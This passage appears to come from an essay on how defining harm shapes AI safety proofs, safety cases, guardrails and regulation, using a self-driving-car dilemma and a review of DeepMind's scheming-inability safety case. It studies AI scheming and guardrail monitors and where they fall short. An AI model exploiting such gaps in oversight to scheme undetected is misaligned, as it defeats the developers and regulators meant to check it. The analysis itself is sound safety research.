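Less mathematical arguments also depend on how harm is defined. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an example in which a company called RobotCorp claims that harms without human malice have a probability below 1 in 20,000. The company allots 1 in 40,000 each to mistakes and to scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. The two figures add up correctly whatever counts as harm, so two readers could check the arithmetic without discovering that they had different harms in mind.

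### What developers can already prove

Some proofs about software avoid this problem. A program is memory-safe if it reads and writes only the memory it is allowed to use. Anthropic's October 2026 report on software verification describes proofs that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Whether a program has used the wrong part of memory depends only on the machine, so these proofs do not require deciding who was affected or what would have happened otherwise.

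A settled definition of harm would still not make a perfect guardrail possible. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers a guardrail that decides which programs an AI agent may run. It proves that if danger depends on what a program computes, and only some programs are dangerous, no algorithm can block all the dangerous programs and no others. No finite blacklist can block all the dangerous ones either. These results do not conflict with the memory-safety proofs, which concern particular programs. A guardrail can still block every dangerous program if it also blocks some harmless ones, so its designer has to decide how many harmless programs to block.

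Work on guaranteed safe AI has moved towards problems where specifications are easier to write. The British research agency ARIA set aside £59 million for a programme that Dalrymple led, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes six teams it funded to study how specifications could reflect societal values. In November 2025 the agency dropped the programme's machine-learning part, partly because its leaders expected many of the capabilities to arrive anyway (ARIA, 2025). It expanded the part that develops tools for writing specifications and checking proofs. ARIA reports that in 2026 the programme changed leaders and turned towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics.

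Bengio continues the work on guardrails at LawZero, which he launched in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reports that LawZero has published a formal safety case for an AI that predicts but pursues no goals, and that would judge and block other models' actions. *AI Safety* (2026) treats this design as one component of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls. Neither line of work has yet proved a general-purpose AI system harmless.

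### A safety case with no definition of severe harm

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the case and reported their findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026).

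The reviewers found that the safety case never defined severe harm. Another DeepMind paper described it as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. That paper excluded harms that happen regularly, so a self-driving car crash would not count.

DeepMind has a point that a company should not decide for everyone which harms are severe. But Barrett and colleagues reply that until society agrees, the company must state what scale of harm its safety case covers, because nobody can review a claim about an undefined property. This seems right, since stating a threshold for one safety case does not impose it on anyone else.

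The reviewers wrote their own definition, drawing on a British government risk scale and New York's RAISE Act, a law on advanced AI models. California has a similar law, SB 53. All three definitions in the table require the harm to come from a single incident.

| | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues | More than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties | More than $1 billion in economic losses |
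| RAISE Act, as the reviewers report it | More than 50 deaths or severe injuries | More than $1 billion in property damage |
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property |

An accident that killed 60 people would meet the numerical threshold in both laws but not the reviewers' threshold. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had also set its threshold at 100 people. A system that killed one person in each of 200 separate accidents would not meet any of the definitions.

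The reviewers' examples show how much a threshold can matter. DeepMind had assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and Barrett and colleagues offer two counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Knight Capital's loss is less than half of the reviewers' threshold, so by their definition it was not severe harm. Their argument needs only one counterexample, but under the two laws even the CrowdStrike crash would qualify only if lost business counts as property damage.

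Besides setting a threshold, SB 53 covers only certain routes to harm, such as expert help with making a biological weapon, or a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The model must "materially contribute" to the harm, which resembles the causal definitions, because a contribution can be material even if something else would have produced the same result. But the law also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form, which works like a counterfactual baseline because it depends on what people could have learned without the model.

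### The car, the fence and the driver

A car manufacturer cannot leave ordinary crashes out of a proof that its self-driving car is harmless. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that injures its driver, Bob, by steering into a safety fence to avoid a worse collision with a stationary car. That collision would have badly injured both drivers. The car would have hit the stationary car in 8 seconds, but Bob needs 10 seconds to take control after an alert. Bob claims that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved into the oncoming lane and back without being hurt.

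Beckers and colleagues give Bob a utility of 1 if he is uninjured, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the other car. Suppose that an alert would give him a 10% chance of escaping unhurt, and that otherwise he would hit the other car. The table shows the expected harm to Bob from each of the car's three options. The first three rows use Richens and colleagues' counterfactual formula, and the next three use Beckers and colleagues' default utility.

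| How harm is measured | Hit the fence | Do nothing | Alert Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Baseline: hit the fence | 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Baseline: alert Bob | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Default: uninjured, full causal test | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Default: uninjured, but-for test | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Default: injury from the fence | 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Bob's average utility | 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 |

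If the baseline is doing nothing, no option counts as harmful, so a car that drives straight into the stationary one satisfies the specification.

The fourth row gives a stranger result, in which alerting Bob counts as the least harmful option however small his chance of escape, as long as it is not zero. The full causal test lets us hold fixed that Bob's car did not hit the other one. With that fixed, he would have been unhurt if his car had not hit the fence, so hitting the fence does a harm of 0.5. When an alert fails, the best alternative outcome for Bob in their equations is the injury from the fence, so the harm is also 0.5. But an alert fails only 90% of the time, so its expected harm is 0.45. A manufacturer could therefore prove that its car minimises harm in this sense, even though the car would let Bob crash nine times out of ten.

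Beckers and colleagues do not recommend minimising harm alone. Their verdict that hitting the fence does not strictly harm Bob assumes that the car can only hit the fence or do nothing. If the model also lets the car alert Bob, and he is as good a driver as he claims, hitting the fence strictly harms him. They aim to show exactly what Bob and the manufacturer disagree about, not to settle the dispute.

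Anyone writing a harm specification for this car would have to fix at least five inputs:

- Whose utility counts. If only Bob matters, his plan to swerve into the oncoming lane costs nothing. Counting the oncoming drivers makes an alert more dangerous, and counting the driver of the stationary car makes doing nothing worse.
- The baseline, or the default utility. A default of being uninjured makes the fence harmful, while a default equal to the injury from the fence makes it harmless. The list of options matters too, because an alert cannot serve as the baseline if the model leaves it out.
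- The causal path. Beckers and colleagues also imagine a military drone that bombs a refugee camp which rebels were about to attack, killing people who would have died anyway. If all paths count and the baseline is not bombing, the drone did no harm. If the modeller leaves out the bombing's effect on the rebels, it did as much harm as if no attack had been coming.
- The time span. If Bob recovers fully within a year, a definition that looks only at his well-being a year later finds no harm. Starting the clock earlier adds options, since a minute before the crash the car might simply have slowed down.
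- The threshold. A specification that counts only outcomes with a utility below 0.3 ignores the injury from the fence, even if Bob could easily have avoided it.

Interventionist harm depends less on the baseline in this case. Hitting the fence gives Bob the highest average utility of the three options, so it does him no interventionist harm whichever one is the baseline.

### What tests can establish about an agent's harm

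Even when the inputs are fixed, a developer may not be able to measure the result. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt ask how much harm an AI agent expects its decisions to cause. They assume that the agent behaves as if it has a causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the outcomes of each decision. An observer can see those outcomes but not the model.

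Suppose the agent gives patients the treatment that raises survival from 50% to 80%. If a share p survives with treatment and a share q without it, the expected counterfactual harm lies between

max(0, q − p) and min(q, 1 − p)

which gives the same range of 0% to 20% as before. (The limits printed in the paper would give 30% to 50% here. Those are the limits for patients who would live either way.)

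The paper also gives a causal definition, based on the probability that the treatment would have killed patients whom the agent left untreated and who survived. The limits on this probability are 0% and 40%. If a regulator allowed at most 25%, tests could clear the agent under the counterfactual definition but not under the causal one.

Yet both ranges describe the same 0 to 20 deaths in every 100 patients. The counterfactual range is a share of all 100, and the causal range is a share of the 50 who survive untreated. A numerical limit on harm is therefore meaningless unless it specifies the group it applies to. This causal definition is also simpler than that of Beckers and colleagues, with no default utility and no facts to hold fixed, so its range does not apply to theirs.

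For some definitions, an agent's behaviour reveals even less. Bellot and his co-authors prove that the observed results are always consistent with the agent believing its decisions are counterfactually fair, but never show that it believes they are close to fair.

### Requiring safety under every definition

A cautious developer might avoid choosing a definition by requiring the system to be harmless under all of them. In Bob's case this forbids everything, since each of the three options does some harm in at least one row of the table. Tolerating an expected harm of up to 0.1 does not help, because the fence still fails in the fourth row. If that row were dropped, the fence would be the only option allowed. Adding a definition can rule out options but never allow new ones, so a more thorough developer is more likely to leave the car with no permitted option.

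Interventionist harm is an exception when only one person is affected. The option with the highest average utility can't be worse on average than any baseline, so at least one option always passes. This isn't guaranteed with two people. If a road worker is standing behind the fence, hitting the fence harms her compared with doing nothing, and doing nothing harms Bob compared with hitting it.

The approach works better when almost everyone considers one of the options harmless, as when a chatbot can decline to answer. But declining can be dangerous, for example when someone asks what to do about an overdose. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* acknowledges that situations where abstaining is risky require a separate analysis and a cautious default action. Someone then has to decide which action is cautious, and the dispute in Bob's case is entirely about that decision.

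### Choosing one definition openly

A regulator could instead publish one definition of harm for each use and require proofs to use it. SB 53 takes a similar approach to catastrophes, although it does not require proofs. People who disagree with a definition can at least see what a proof covers and campaign to change the definition.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 judges the safety of self-driving cars against careful and competent human drivers. This baseline is sensible because these cars replace human drivers. It also changes the verdict on Bob's injury. A competent driver who noticed a stationary car 8 seconds ahead would probably have braked in time, so under this standard the car harmed him. The manufacturer would have to explain why its car could not brake, which is a better question than whether the car should have hit the fence.

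A regulator can choose a definition openly and still choose badly, so it should test the definition on cases like Bob's before adopting it, just as a programmer tests a specification on examples. The definition in the fourth row of the table, for example, looks reasonable until one calculates which option it favours. Before it decides, the regulator should also consult the people who will bear the harm, since in Amsterdam the people affected objected to the whole project.

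### Keeping several definitions and deferring

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues against giving an AI system a single definite objective when it makes high-stakes decisions about people's lives. He starts from theorems in ethics which appear to show that no formal measure of what is good for a population can respect all our strong intuitions, so a system that maximises any such measure would violate some of them. He proposes that systems should be uncertain about their objectives, and uses the theorems to derive lower bounds on that uncertainty.

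The simplest bound of this kind applies when n conditions cannot all hold together and a system spreads its confidence over several objectives. Each objective violates at least one condition, so the probabilities of violating the conditions add up to at least 1. At least one condition must therefore have a probability of violation of 1/n or more.

For example, the majority comparisons between the three tuberculosis treatments form a cycle, so every ranking contradicts at least one of the three verdicts. If the system gives a probability of one third to each of the three rankings that contradict only one verdict, it has two-thirds confidence in each verdict. No other assignment of probabilities would make it more confident in all three.

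An AI system with several definitions of harm could act when they agree and ask a person when they don't. Dalrymple and colleagues leave room for this by allowing a distribution over specifications, and Bengio and colleagues suggest that a guardrail could account for uncertainty about how to interpret a specification written in ordinary language. If a doctor has time to talk to her patient, asking is clearly better than guessing whether he would settle for staying stable on medication.

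One objection is that a system that cannot ask needs a rule for turning its uncertainty into a decision. If it averages over its objectives, each action gets a single number, and the system again has one definite objective, which must violate one of the conditions. The choice of rule can also change what the system does. If the car gives equal weight to the six measures of harm in the table, the averages are 0.10 for the fence, 0.30 for an alert and 0.37 for doing nothing, so it hits the fence. A cautious designer might instead have it compare the worst figure for each option. It would then alert Bob, because the worst figure for an alert is 0.45, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 for the other options.

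Eckersley's proposal also treats a conflict between values as if it were uncertainty about a fact. A system can order a test to find out whether a patient has an allergy, but no test will show which baseline is correct. The system's uncertainty about the baseline will shrink only if people tell it what they want. If their answers are consistent, they amount to choosing a definition one case at a time, and if not, they only confirm that people disagree.

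This approach is especially hard to apply to Bob's case. The car would ask him by alerting him, but he needs 10 seconds to respond and has only 8. The designer has to decide beforehand what the car does when nobody can answer in time, and needs a definition of harm to justify that decision.
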